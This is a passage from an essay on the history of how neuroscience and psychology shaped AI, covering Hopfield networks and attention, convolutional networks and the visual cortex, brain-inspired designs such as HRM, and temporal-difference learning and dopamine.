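People also disagree about what the prizewinning models led to. Czischek (2024), in *Nobel Prize in Physics for Artificial Intelligence*, says that transformers and other recent advances are built on the foundation of Hopfield networks and restricted Boltzmann machines. 3:16 AM's *About that Nobel Prize in Physics…* accuses the Nobel organisation of misleading the public about the applications of Hinton's work. Czischek's claim is right if "foundation" means that the models kept people interested in neural networks.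 It is wrong as a description of how language models work, since a transformer does not contain a Boltzmann machine or use its learning rule.

### Modern Hopfield networks and attention

Transformers are, however, mathematically linked to a later kind of Hopfield network. In 2016 Dmitry Krotov and Hopfield found that a network could store many more patterns if they changed its energy function. The original energy depends on the square of the overlap between the network's state and each stored pattern, where the overlap is the number of matching units minus the number that differ. Krotov and Hopfield used higher powers. If one pattern matches all 100 units and another matches 60, the overlaps are 100 and 20. Squaring them makes the better match count 25 times as much, and cubing them makes it count 125 times as much, so a higher power reduces the interference between patterns. With cubes,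 the number of patterns a network can hold grows with the square of the number of units.

In 2020 Hubert Ramsauer and colleagues used an exponential function instead, and allowed units to take any value. Their network updates its state to a weighted average of the stored patterns:

weight of a pattern = e^(β × its match) ÷ (sum of e^(β × match) over all patterns)

The match is again the sum of the products of corresponding values, and β determines how strongly the weights favour the best match. When β is 1, three patterns with matches of 4, 2 and 0 get weights of about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. When β is 2, the first pattern's weight rises to 0.98, and the network recalls it almost perfectly.

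A transformer's attention mechanism uses the same formula as Ramsauer and colleagues' Hopfield network to set how much each stored vector contributes to its output. Unlike that network, attention computes its stored vectors afresh from the current text and uses one set of vectors for matching and another for averaging. Still, Ramsauer and colleagues were right that one attention step has the form of one step of recall in their network.

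The transformer appeared in 2017, three years before anyone published the equivalence between attention and Hopfield networks, so the equivalence does not make attention a descendant of Hopfield's work. Krotov and Hopfield's paper came before the transformer, but it used two-valued units and a different formula. Two methods can also share a formula because they solve similar problems. Since 1964 statisticians have made predictions by averaging known values, giving more weight to cases that are more similar to the new one. With a suitable measure of similarity, this method has the same formula as attention, but that alone does not show that attention came from 1960s statistics.

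The same caution applies to Shankar, Pan and colleagues (2025), who say in a survey of neuroscience and AI that transformer attention and other innovations "mirror neurobiological processes".

An equivalence found after the fact can still be useful. Demming (2024), in *The machine learning victories at the 2024 Nobel Prize Awards*, reports that connections between apparently different architectures may help to explain how opaque models reach their conclusions. An equivalence can also suggest hypotheses about the brain. In 2025 Leo Kozachkov, Jean-Jacques Slotine and Krotov used the mathematics of modern Hopfield networks to propose that astrocytes, brain cells that are not neurons, help to store memories. Hinton still expects researchers to find that the brain does some kind of unlearning during sleep.

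## The visual cortex, convolutional networks and later cortex-inspired designs

Hopfield and Hinton worked from a general picture of the neuron that was already decades old. Convolutional networks are a better test of what neuroscience can contribute, because their design derives from recordings of particular cells in the visual cortex. Their success also encouraged several later attempts to copy the cortex deliberately.

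### What Hubel and Wiesel recorded

David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel discovered what excites cells in the visual cortex partly by accident. Cells in the cat's cortex had stayed silent when the two researchers projected round spots onto the retina. According to *The life of the cortical column*, they had been recording from one cell for several hours in 1958 when they inserted a glass slide with a black dot on it and the cell "went off like a machine gun". It was responding to the faint line cast by the slide's moving edge, not to the dot.

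In *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex*, Hubel and Wiesel (1962) described 303 cells from 40 anaesthetised cats. A cell's receptive field is the region of the retina where light can change its firing. In 233 of the cells, which they called simple, the field consisted of side-by-side strips. Light on some strips excited the cell and light on the others suppressed it, so diffuse light had almost no effect. The best stimulus was often a bar of light that just covered an excitatory strip, and turning the bar by more than 5 to 10 degrees usually greatly weakened or abolished the response.

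The other 70 cells, which they called complex, also responded best to a particular orientation, but their responses depended much less on position. One responded to a thin horizontal slit almost anywhere in a field three degrees across.

Hubel and Wiesel suggested how the brain might build these cells. Cells in the lateral geniculate body, the relay between eye and cortex, have round fields. If several with fields along a straight line feed one simple cell in the cortex, that cell will respond to a bar. A complex cell could then collect signals from simple cells that share an orientation but have slightly different positions. Hubel and Wiesel called these schemes "obviously tentative". They also suggested that complex cells might feed a still higher cell that recognises a whole shape wherever it falls, which would save the brain from needing thousands of cells for each shape, one for every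 position. Convolutional networks solve the same problem of recognising a shape in any position without a separate detector for each one.

### Fukushima's neocognitron

In 1975 Kunihiko Fukushima, an engineer at the Japanese broadcaster NHK, published a network that treated the same pattern in two places as two different patterns. *Neocognitron* (Fukushima, 1980) solved this problem with alternating layers of "S-cells" and "C-cells", modelled on simple and complex cells.

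An S-cell receives input from a small patch of the previous layer and responds to one feature, such as the peak at the top of a letter A. A C-cell responds when any one of several neighbouring S-cells detects that feature, so it tolerates small shifts in the feature's position. The next S-layer responds to combinations of features, such as a peak above two junctions, and the next C-layer tolerates larger shifts. After three such pairs of layers, a single C-cell responds to the whole letter anywhere in the image.

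Fukushima arranged the S-cells in planes. All the cells in a plane had the same pattern of input connections, each centered on a different position in the image. The network learned without being told the right answers. When a pattern appeared, the program picked the most active S-cells, strengthened the connections that had activated them, and copied each change to every other cell in the same plane. After 20 presentations of each digit from 0 to 4, the network could tell them apart even when they were shifted or distorted. It could also learn all ten digits, but only after careful tuning, and Fukushima's computer didn't have enough memory for a larger network.

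The evidence that neuroscience influenced Fukushima's network is very strong, because he wrote at the time that the visual nervous system had suggested its structure. He knew that Hubel and Wiesel's hierarchy was partly wrong, since some fibres run straight from the geniculate body to complex cells, but he thought it captured the main flow of information. He then extended the hierarchy beyond their data, on the grounds that some cells further along the monkey's visual pathway respond to complicated shapes, such as the silhouette of a hand, almost regardless of position.

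Fukushima had much less support for copying connections across a plane, and he admitted that nobody knew whether real synapses develop this way. His best evidence came from fish and amphibians. If an experimenter removes half of the tectum, a visual centre in the brain, the whole retina forms a compressed but orderly map on the remaining half. xcorr's *Is early vision like a convolutional neural net?* (2021) calls the orderly map from the retina to the cortex one of the enduring facts of visual neuroscience. But an orderly map only shows that neighbouring points on the retina connect to neighbouring cells, which could still compute quite different things.

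### Convolution and weight sharing

In a simple example of convolution, a detector with weights −1 and +1 moves along a row of pixels, subtracting each pixel from its right-hand neighbour. If the row has brightness 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, the output is 0, 1, 0, 0, where the 1 marks the edge between dark and light. If the edge moves one pixel to the left, the row becomes 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 and the same weights still find the edge, giving 1, 0, 0, 0.

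A second layer can average these outputs in pairs. The result is 0.5, 0 for both rows, so later layers receive the same signal even though the edge has moved. The detector acts like Hubel and Wiesel's simple cells, and the averaging, a form of pooling, acts like their complex cells.

In *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* (1989), Le Cun, Boser and colleagues at AT&T Bell Laboratories trained such a network by backpropagation. A year earlier, the group had chosen the weights of the first few layers by hand, but this network learned all its weights from about 9,800 examples, most of them handwritten digits from American envelopes.

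The first layer had 2,304 units, arranged in four feature maps of 24 × 24 units each. All the units in a map detected the same feature. Each unit was connected to a 5 × 5 patch of the 28 × 28 input and had a bias, so it used 26 weights. The table compares this design with two alternatives that have the same number of units.

| Design of the first layer | Weights used by each unit | Weights to learn |
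|---|---|---|
| Every unit sees the whole input | 785 | 1,808,640 |
| Every unit sees one patch and has its own weights | 26 | 59,904 |
| Every unit sees one patch and shares its weights with the rest of its map | 26 | 104 |

Restricting each unit to a patch cuts the number of weights by a factor of 30, and sharing weights between units cuts it by a further factor of 576. With only a few thousand training digits, a network with 1.8 million free weights in its first layer would probably have memorised them and failed on new ones. The complete network had 98,442 connections but only 2,578 independent weights and biases. The group reached that number partly by deleting the least useful weights from a network with four times as many, a technique they named Optimal Brain Damage.

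The finished network misclassified 3.4% of the test digits. Rejecting the 9% of handwritten digits with the least confident classifications reduced the error rate on the rest to 1%. Training took about three days on a workstation.

Le Cun and colleagues justified the design by the geometry of images. Shape recognition was known to work well when it started from local features, and a detector that helps in one part of an image will probably help elsewhere. They called their alternating layers reminiscent of Fukushima's neocognitron. But they credited weight sharing to Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, and did not cite Hubel and Wiesel, so the paper seems to have drawn on biology indirectly, through Fukushima.

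In a 2015 review in *Nature*, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton wrote that simple and complex cells had directly inspired the convolutional and pooling layers of convolutional networks. But LeCun has also called the neural inspiration "very tenuous", and gave this as his reason for leaving the word "neural" out of the networks' name.

### Gershman's objection

Gershman objects that weight sharing, the most useful feature of these networks, contradicted the recordings that inspired them. Weight sharing makes the receptive fields in a map identical copies in different places. But Hubel and Wiesel's first report on the cat's cortex, in 1959, described simple cells with many kinds of receptive field. Some had narrow centres and broad flanks, while others had large centres and narrow flanks. In many, the two flanks differed in size and shape, and some had only two regions. The fields ranged from 4 to 10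 degrees across, a large spread given that the fovea, the part of the retina with the sharpest vision, covers about one degree.

Cells in the visual cortex also differed in their resting activity, in their response to movement and in which eye activated them. The neocognitron and its descendants left out all of these differences. In 1974 Hubel and Wiesel reported that receptive fields grow larger with distance from the fovea, which again conflicts with the networks' use of identical copies of each feature detector across the image. Using identical copies was still useful because it let engineers train networks with far fewer weights.

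The variety of cells conflicts with weight sharing less than it seems to. A convolutional layer has many maps, each with its own detector, so it can include detectors with narrow centres, wide centres and unequal flanks. Weight sharing only requires the same set of detectors at every position. Hubel and Wiesel's 1962 description roughly fits this requirement, since they thought the cortex represented each small region of the visual field once for each orientation.

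The change in receptive field size with distance from the fovea does contradict weight sharing, and Fukushima could have known about it. Gershman points out that he didn't cite Hubel and Wiesel's 1974 paper, but they had already reported in their 1962 paper, which he did cite, that receptive fields are smaller near the centre of gaze. Hubel and Wiesel called the 1974 paper "Uniformity of monkey striate cortex" because they had found that the fields grow in step with the decrease in cortex per degree of the visual field, so equal-sized pieces of cortex do much the same job everywhere. This resembles weight sharing more than Gershman's summary suggests. It still doesn't show that any two cells have the same weights, and nobody has found a process that would copy a change at one synapse to hundreds of others.

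Defenders of neuroscience can reply that the rest of the design did come from biology: local receptive fields, alternating detection and pooling, and a hierarchy from simple features to complex ones. Aimone (2017), in *Exponential scaling of neural algorithms*, traces deep networks to findings of the 1950s and 1960s that early sensory cortex is modular and hierarchical, with representations that grow more complex at each stage. This is right about Fukushima, who says so in his paper. It also names a finding and the operation that uses it, a standard that few other claims in the history of AI can meet.

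How much credit neuroscience deserves for convolutional networks depends on how much the biologically inspired parts contributed. In the first layer of LeCun's network, weight sharing reduced the number of weights by a much larger factor than local receptive fields did. Weight sharing also didn't depend on knowledge of the visual cortex. Rumelhart and his colleagues used it, and Alex Waibel's group used it in the late 1980s to recognise speech, with copies of a detector spread over time instead of space.

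### AlexNet and vision transformers

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered a convolutional network, now known as AlexNet, in the ImageNet competition, which required programs to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Its top five guesses omitted the right category for 15.3% of the photographs, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. AlexNet followed LeCun's basic plan but added rectified units, local normalization and some other refinements. The most obvious difference was size. AlexNet had about 60 million weights and biases, some 23,000 times as many as the 1989 network, and learned from 1.2 million photographs on two graphics processors.

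AlexNet's designers justified convolution by arguing, in a passage Ungar reproduces in his lecture slides, that convolutional networks make "strong and mostly correct assumptions about the nature of images", namely that nearby pixels depend on each other and that the same statistics hold across the image. If those assumptions hold, a cat's brain and an engineer could arrive at local detectors independently, because both have to deal with the same kind of image.

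In a discussion published by the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, LeCun recalls that companies were using convolutional networks widely within months in 2013, and that the networks later went into the automatic emergency brakes of cars.

In 2020 Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google tested whether image recognition needed convolution. Their vision transformer cuts an image into patches, typically 16 × 16 pixels, and treats them much as a language model treats words. Any patch can influence any other from the first layer onwards. When the researchers trained it on ImageNet's 1.3 million images, it did a few percentage points worse than convolutional networks of similar size. When they trained it first on 300 million images, it matched or beat the best convolutional networks, so with enough data the network could learn most of what convolution builds in.

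This weakens the claim that biology supplied the essential parts, because the vision transformer drops the small receptive fields and gradual pooling that came from Hubel and Wiesel through Fukushima. It keeps weight sharing, since it processes every patch with the same weights. Local processing is still useful, however. The Swin Transformer of 2021 restored local windows and a hierarchy of scales, and in 2022 a modernised convolutional network called ConvNeXt performed about as well as comparable transformers. The features that came from the cortex are probably best seen as a substitute for data, which was scarce in 1989 and 2012.

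### Numenta and the Thousand Brains Project

Convolutional networks use a small part of what was known about the cortex in 1962. Aimone argued that neuroscientists had since extended those findings in many ways that machine learning had not yet used. He expected algorithms based on feedback between brain areas to come after deep learning. Several groups had already tried to build such systems.

Jeff Hawkins, the inventor of the PalmPilot, co-founded Numenta in 2005 on the theory that every part of the neocortex runs the same algorithm, which learns sequences and predicts what comes next. Numenta's version of this algorithm, hierarchical temporal memory, arranges units in columns. A unit's dendrites learn to recognise the activity that usually comes just before its own input, and that activity then primes the unit to fire. When the expected input arrives, the primed unit fires first and inhibits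 the rest of its column. If no unit was primed, the whole column fires, which marks the input as unexpected. The units learn by local rules similar to Hebb's, without backpropagation.

The system worked best at monitoring streams of data for unusual events, a task that requires a surprise signal. It scored highest on a public benchmark in 2015, though Numenta had created it. In a 2016 comparison by Numenta's researchers, the system predicted demand for New York taxis about as well as an LSTM and adapted faster when the pattern changed. It never became competitive in vision or language. Numenta later applied one of its principles, that only a few units should be active at once, to ordinary deep networks.

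Hawkins's more recent theory is that each column of the cortex learns models of whole objects by combining what it senses with where on the object it senses it, and that thousands of columns then vote on what the object is. The Thousand Brains Project, which began at Numenta and is now a separate non-profit, is building software on this principle. In 2025 its developers reported that their system could recognise 77 household objects and their orientations in simulation, and that it learned from fewer examples and with less computation than deep networks. Those are the advantages one would hope to get from copying a brain, but the test was small.

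### Vicarious and Hinton's capsules

Dileep George, another of Numenta's founders, left to start Vicarious in 2010 with Scott Phoenix. Their recursive cortical network represents the outline of an object separately from its surface, links neighbouring parts of an outline, and uses feedback from higher layers to decide which parts belong together. They based all three features on studies of the visual cortex. In *Science* in 2017, the company reported that the network solved 66.6% of Google's reCAPTCHA text puzzles, the distorted words that websites used to block automated programs. The network also read text in photographs more accurately than a deep network trained on about 300 times as much data.

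This is the most impressive result of any of these projects, but it involved letters, which suit a model built around outlines. The method did not spread to general image recognition. In 2022 Alphabet's robotics company Intrinsic bought Vicarious, and George and part of the research team joined DeepMind.

Hinton proposed capsules because he objected to pooling in convolutional networks. Pooling discards exact positions by design, so a network might accept a face whose mouth is in the wrong place. A capsule is a small group of units that represents both whether a part is present and its pose, meaning its position, size and orientation. Each capsule predicts the pose of the whole object, and the network recognises the object when the predictions of several parts agree. Hinton compared capsules to minicolumns, which are small vertical groups of cells in the cortex, but he also relied on psychological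 evidence that people impose a frame of reference on the shapes they see.

In 2017 Sara Sabour, Nicholas Frosst and Hinton reported that capsules had an error rate of 0.25% on a standard set of handwritten digits and did particularly well on overlapping pairs of digits. Capsules did much less well on colour photographs. In 2019 two Google engineers, Paul Barham and Michael Isard, cited capsules as a promising idea that was hard to test at scale because existing software and hardware ran it very inefficiently. In the same year another group found that the procedure for matching parts to wholes often did no better than assigning them uniformly or at random. In 2021 Hinton moved on to a related design called GLOM, but said in the paper that he was not describing a working system.

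None of these designs displaced convolutional networks or transformers. Sutton would say they built in too much structure. Barham and Isard's point suggests a less damning explanation. Graphics processors favour large, regular multiplications, so an algorithm that needs other operations is at a disadvantage however good it is. Both explanations fit the designs' good results on small tasks, where built-in structure helps most and speed matters least.

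### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

The most closely examined recent case is the *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025), or HRM, from the Singapore start-up Sapient Intelligence. It has only 27 million parameters, and its developers trained it on about 1,000 examples for each kind of problem.

"Hierarchical Reasoning Model" cites three features of the brain. Higher areas of the cortex integrate information over longer periods than lower areas do, different rhythms of activity separate slow processes from fast ones, and feedback loops let the brain refine its representations repeatedly. The model, HRM, therefore has two modules, each a small transformer. In each cycle, the low-level module updates several times, and the high-level module then updates once to set a new direction. After a round of cycles, the model starts another round from where it stopped, for up to 16 rounds. In the standard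 arrangement, each module has four layers, a cycle has two low-level updates and one high-level update, and a round has two cycles. Over 16 rounds, the computation is 4 × 3 × 2 × 16 = 384 layers deep, although the model stores only eight layers of weights.

The developers also took a shortcut in training by calculating gradients only from the last step of each module. Full backpropagation through all these steps requires storing every intermediate state, which they considered both memory-intensive and biologically implausible.

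The developers' main test was ARC-AGI, a collection of puzzles run by the ARC Prize Foundation. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The developers reported that their model scored 40.3% on the public puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, compared with 34.5% for o3-mini-high, a much larger OpenAI model. They reported a score of 5% for their model on the harder ARC-AGI-2. They concluded that their results challenged AI researchers' preference for non-hierarchical models.

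The researchers also compared the model with real brains. After training, activity in the high-level module varied along about three times as many independent dimensions as activity in the low-level module. In the mouse cortex, the corresponding ratio between higher and lower areas is about 2.25. The researchers acknowledged that this was only a correlation.

### What ARC Prize's ablations showed

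ARC Prize tested HRM on puzzles that the model's developers had not seen, and published the results in August 2025 as *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. HRM scored 32% on ARC-AGI-1, which ARC Prize called impressive for such a small model, and 2% on ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize then changed parts of the system to find out which of them produced the ARC-AGI-1 score.

When the researchers replaced the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size, without tuning it, it scored within about five percentage points of HRM. The fast and slow modules, which were based on the theory about the cortex, therefore made little difference to the score.

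The outer loop, in which the model repeatedly revises its answer, mattered far more. Adding one round of revision raised the score on the public puzzles by 13 points, and going from one round to eight doubled the score. Revision helped mainly during training. A model trained with many rounds still did well with only one at test time.

The training data explained much of the rest. HRM trains on the example pairs from the puzzles it will later solve, though not on the test answers. When ARC Prize removed all other puzzles from the training set, the score fell only from 41% to 31%, so most of the performance came from fitting those particular puzzles. The developers had also multiplied the training data by rotating, flipping and recolouring the grids. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) describes the standard test procedure, in which the model answers many altered versions of each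 puzzle. The program then reverses the alterations and selects the most common answers, a useful technique that has no connection with the cortex.

### The Tiny Recursive Model and its successors

Two months later Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung, published a simpler model in *Less is More* (2025) and dropped the biological argument. Her Tiny Recursive Model, or TRM, has one network in place of HRM's two modules. It keeps a current answer and a set of working notes. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), it updates the notes several times using the question, the answer and the existing notes, then uses the notes to improve the answer, and repeats the whole process up to 16 times. TRM has 7 million parameters and scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. The paper won first place in the foundation's paper awards.

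In Jolicoeur-Martineau's ablations on difficult Sudoku puzzles, her best version solved 87.4% of them, compared with 55% for HRM. Putting back two separate networks reduced this to 82.4%, and putting back HRM's shortcut for calculating gradients reduced it to 56.5%. So the change that helped most was replacing that shortcut with fuller backpropagation. HRM's developers had defended the shortcut as more like the brain's way of learning and had called fuller backpropagation implausible.

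Later work has mostly followed her. *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025) cites analyses suggesting that HRM's gains came largely from recurrence, the repeated use of the same network, rather than from its explicit hierarchy. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* cautions that a "tiny" model can still take a lot of computation to run, because reusing weights reduces the number a model has to store but not the number of passes it has to run. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) builds on papers including one that explains TRM as a form of policy improvement, an idea from reinforcement learning, and another that explains it as a search among attractors, which are stable states like the memories of a Hopfield network.

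HRM's main ingredients also had precedents in machine learning. *Nested Shared-Operator Recursion on ARC-AGI-1* (2026), a study of HRM and two of its successors, cites earlier networks that worked on several timescales, a method that lets a network set its own computing time, and a 2019 design that applies one layer repeatedly until its output stops changing. None of these ideas depended on knowledge of the cortex. Believing in their theory may still have helped HRM's developers, because it led them to try a small looping network when most of the field was building larger language models. If so, the brain was a used as a productive source of ideas, although their explanation of why the network worked was largely wrong.

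## Temporal-difference learning and dopamine

Computer scientists developed temporal-difference (TD) learning in the 1970s and 1980s, partly from ideas about how animals learn. Neuroscientists recognised it in brain recordings only in the 1990s, whereas convolutional networks and the Hierarchical Reasoning Model started from findings about the cortex. TD learning therefore owes more to psychology than to neuroscience.

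### Blocking and the Rescorla-Wagner rule

In the late 1960s, Leon Kamin's experiments on "blocking" showed that an animal does not always link two events that repeatedly happen close together, as psychologists had once thought it would. Suppose a rabbit hears a tone before each puff of air to its eye until it learns to close its inner eyelid at the tone. The experimenter then presents a light together with the tone before many more puffs. When the light later appears alone, the rabbit hardly responds. A rabbit that skips the tone-only stage does learn to respond to the light.

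Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner explained blocking in 1972 by proposing that animals learn only when something surprises them. Each cue has a strength, and the strengths of all the cues present add up to a prediction:

change in a cue's strength = learning rate × (size of the event − total strength of all cues present)

If the puff has a size of 1 and the tone already has a strength of 1, the difference is zero, so the light's strength stays at zero. If both cues start at zero and gain strength at the same rate, each ends up at 0.5.

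The engineers Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff published almost the same rule in 1960, 12 years before Rescorla and Wagner, as a way to reduce the squared error of an adaptive circuit. The only differences are that Rescorla and Wagner's cues were either present or absent, whereas Widrow and Hoff's inputs could take any value, and that only Rescorla and Wagner's learning rate depended on the cue and the event. The psychologists worked from data on animals, so the two pairs seem to have reached the rule independently.

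Rescorla and Wagner's rule treats a whole trial as one event, so it ignores timing. It also fails to explain second-order conditioning. Ivan Pavlov described a dog that had learned to salivate at a metronome, which predicted food. An assistant then showed the dog a black square before the metronome, without giving it food. Within ten trials the dog salivated at the square. Under the rule, the prediction on these trials is 1 and the outcome is 0, so the square should have acquired a negative strength.

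### How the error moves to the cue

TD learning deals with both problems by comparing each prediction with the next one. The quantity it predicts is the total reward still to come, and its error is

TD error = reward + (discount × next prediction) − current prediction

The discount is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. The learner changes the current prediction by the learning rate times the error.

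Suppose each trial has three steps: a light comes on, there is a pause, and a drop of juice arrives, which counts as a reward of 1. The discount factor is 1, the learning rate is 0.5, and all predictions start at zero. The light comes at unpredictable times, so the prediction just before it stays at zero.

| Trial | Error at the light | Error at the pause | Error at the juice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
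| 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

On the first trial, only the juice is unexpected, and it raises the prediction for the pause to 0.5. On the second trial, reaching the pause is therefore better than expected, which raises the prediction for the light to 0.25. By the tenth trial, nearly all the error occurs at the light. If the juice then does not arrive, the error at that moment is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1.

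The rule also explains Pavlov's black square. Once the metronome predicts food, hearing it raises the learner's prediction of food, and the learner treats that rise just like food. A chess program can learn in the same way. *A Rewarding Line of Work*, in Communications of the ACM, explains that a move that raises the predicted chance of winning counts as an immediate reward, so the program can learn from it before the game ends.

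### Who invented it

Arthur Samuel of IBM was the first to use temporal-difference learning, in a checkers program he published in 1959. The program gave each position a score and used the difference between the scores of successive positions to correct the earlier score (Sutton, 1988). Samuel did not mention animal learning. He seems to have followed Claude Shannon's suggestion that a chess program might improve by adjusting its scoring as it played.

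Psychologists use the term secondary reinforcer for something, like money, that becomes rewarding because it predicts a basic reward such as food. Marvin Minsky may have been the first to realise, in his 1954 thesis, that this principle could matter for learning machines, and in 1961 he linked it to Samuel's program. Few people pursued the idea over the next decade.

Harry Klopf, a scientist working for the US Air Force, revived the subject in 1972 with a theory that neurons are hedonists, which seek excitation as a reward and avoid inhibition as a punishment. His theory is further from TD learning than Samuel's method was, but one of his ideas survives. He proposed that a synapse that has just helped its neuron fire stays eligible for change for a while, so a delayed reward can still strengthen it.

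Many TD programs do the same job with an "eligibility trace", a fading record of recent inputs. If the trace halves at each step in the example above, the first drop of juice immediately raises the prediction for the light by 0.25. Klopf's proposal about neurons was a hypothesis. Researchers reported good evidence for traces of this kind at real synapses in 2014 and 2015, long after programmers had started to use them.

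Richard Sutton came across Klopf's work as a psychology student at Stanford. He told Communications of the ACM that most of what he read there about machine learning concerned pattern recognition, but "I knew from psychology that animals do very different things". He meant that animals act to get rewards. He wrote to Klopf, and in 1978 he joined Andrew Barto on a project at the University of Massachusetts meant to test Klopf's ideas.

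In 1978 Sutton wrote about learning rules that respond to changes in successive predictions, and in 1981 he and Barto published a model of conditioning. In 1983, with Charles Anderson, they used TD learning in a program that learned to balance a pole on a moving cart. In 1988 Sutton turned TD learning into a general method of prediction and proved some of its mathematical properties. If a TD learner puts Saturday's chance of rain at 50% on Monday and 75% on Tuesday, it raises its forecast for days like Monday without waiting to see whether it rains.

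### Did the animal data inspire the algorithm?

Gershman concludes that animal learning inspired TD learning "only in a fairly weak sense", because he finds no TD algorithm in Sutton and Barto's 1981 paper. However, Sutton listed the 1981 model among the TD methods proposed for conditioning, and the US National Science Foundation, which helped fund the research, also dates Sutton and Barto's use of TD learning to explain conditioning to 1981.

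The disagreement comes from what the 1981 rule contained. It changed each connection according to the change in the model's output from one moment to the next, which is the core of TD learning. But the output combined the prediction with the food itself. When the food ended, the output fell, and the rule produced a negative error even if the meal had gone exactly as expected. The later rule separates reward from prediction and predicts all future reward. After an animal eats an expected meal, the prediction falls because there is less food to come, but the reward cancels out that fall.

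This complete form of the error appeared in the 1983 paper on pole balancing, before Sutton and Barto applied it to conditioning. That supports Gershman's view that the decisive change was a better analysis of the problem. The program had to predict how well it would do in the long run, and conditioning experiments did not force anyone to define the prediction that way.

Gershman's test is too demanding, though, because data can suggest the main part of a rule without determining its exact form. Sutton and Barto say that theories of animal learning and Klopf's work strongly influenced their early research on TD learning, and that they recognised the relationship to Samuel's and Minsky's work only afterwards. They also say that secondary reinforcement was one of their main reasons for developing the method. So psychology passes the tests of order and transmission, and it does fairly well on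 content, because a prediction that acts as a reward is a mathematical version of a secondary reinforcer.

The case that psychology was irreplaceable is weaker. Samuel had used the idea behind temporal-difference (TD) learning without any apparent help from psychology. Ian Witten published the simplest TD rule in 1977, as part of a controller that grew out of earlier work on trial-and-error machines, and Sutton and Barto discovered this in 1981. Witten's paper had little influence, so psychology may have mattered most by bringing the method to people who were determined to develop it.

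The theory soon gave psychology a new prediction. A familiar cue normally blocks learning about a new cue presented with it, but the theory implied that an animal should still learn about the new cue if it came first, because the earlier cue gives new information about when the event will happen. Nobody had observed this when Sutton and Barto proposed their model, but James Kehoe and colleagues confirmed it in rabbits in 1987.

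### The Turing Award

ACM, a computing society, gave Barto and Sutton the 2024 Turing Award for their work on the "conceptual and algorithmic foundations of reinforcement learning" (ACM, 2025). ACM fairly credits both psychology and mathematics as sources of that work. It says that observations from psychology motivated them to formulate reinforcement learning as a general problem, and that they took their mathematical framework from Markov decision processes, a standard way to describe a series of decisions whose results depend partly on chance.

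ACM also describes reinforcement learning as "partly inspired by neuroscience". Klopf's theory of neurons is the best support for this. Gershman mentions that Sutton and Barto considered whether their rules were biologically plausible and knew about contemporary research such as Eric Kandel's studies of habituation, the weakening of a response to a repeated stimulus. But the link to dopamine, the part of neuroscience that people now associate with TD learning, came later.

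### What the dopamine cells did

Dopamine is a chemical that cells in the midbrain release across large areas of the brain. In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner found that rats would keep pressing a lever to stimulate certain parts of their brains. Later research linked the effect to dopamine pathways, which suggested that dopamine signals reward. The death of dopamine cells causes Parkinson's disease, which impairs movement, so Wolfram Schultz and his colleagues recorded from these cells while monkeys moved their arms.

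In experiments published in 1990, monkeys reached into a covered box that sometimes contained food. The activity of their dopamine cells was largely unrelated to the movement. Many cells fired when the monkey first touched the food, but not when it touched the wire with no food on it. After training with a different box, whose opening signalled that food was available, the cells fired when the box opened and no longer fired when the monkey touched the food.

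In 1992 Schultz's group trained monkeys to press a lever for apple juice when a light came on. The dopamine cells' response moved from the juice to the light. A year later the group added a signal one second before the light to show which of two levers to press, and the response moved to that signal. When a monkey pressed the wrong lever and got no juice, many of the cells fired less than normal at about the time the juice usually came.

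These responses resemble the errors in the example above. In 1996 Read Montague, Peter Dayan and Terrence Sejnowski set out the theory. They assumed that a cell fires at its normal rate plus the TD error, and that a negative error appears as a pause because a cell cannot fire at a negative rate. They also gave the model a separate internal signal for each moment after a cue, which it needed to detect an overdue reward. In 1997 Schultz, Dayan and Montague combined the recordings and the theory in a widely cited paper in *Science*. Unexpected juice made the cells fire, expected juice had little effect because the cue had already made them fire, and missing juice made them pause.

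Dopamine can't have inspired TD learning, because the earliest published link between the two seems to be a conference abstract from 1992, four years after Sutton's general theory and 33 years after Samuel's program. The idea went from engineering to biology. Sutton told Communications of the ACM that the match was "the biggest interaction between engineering and biology" ever, and he may well be right.

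Later experiments strengthened the match between dopamine and the temporal-difference error. In 2013 Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues used light to make rats' dopamine cells fire when an expected reward arrived, and the rats then learned about a cue despite blocking, which would normally have prevented it. In 2022 Naoshige Uchida's laboratory at Harvard reported that during training the dopamine response in mice moved gradually backwards from reward to cue, through the times in between, much as the error does in the table.

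### Distributional reinforcement learning

Ordinary TD learning predicts only the average future reward, so it can't distinguish a certain reward of 5 from an even chance of 0 or 10. In 2017 Marc Bellemare, Will Dabney and Rémi Munos at DeepMind built an agent that instead predicted the probability of each possible total future reward. On a scale where 100% is human performance, its median score on 57 Atari games was 178%, compared with 79% for the company's first well-known Atari agent.

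Dabney and colleagues then worked with Uchida's laboratory to look for something similar in the brain, and published the results in *Nature* in 2020. A group of simple learners can represent a range of rewards if some learn faster from good surprises and others from bad ones. For the gamble between 0 and 10, a learner that weights good surprises three times as heavily as bad ones settles at a prediction of 7.5, where the upward push of 3 × 2.5 balances the downward push of 7.5. A learner that weights both equally settles at 5, and one that weights bad surprises three times as heavily settles at 2.5. A reward of 6 produces a negative error in the first learner and positive errors in the other two.

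Dopamine cells in mice differed in a similar way. Some switched from a pause to a burst at a higher level of reward than others, and these cells also tended to react more strongly to good surprises. The researchers could use the cells' responses to estimate the range of rewards the mice had received.

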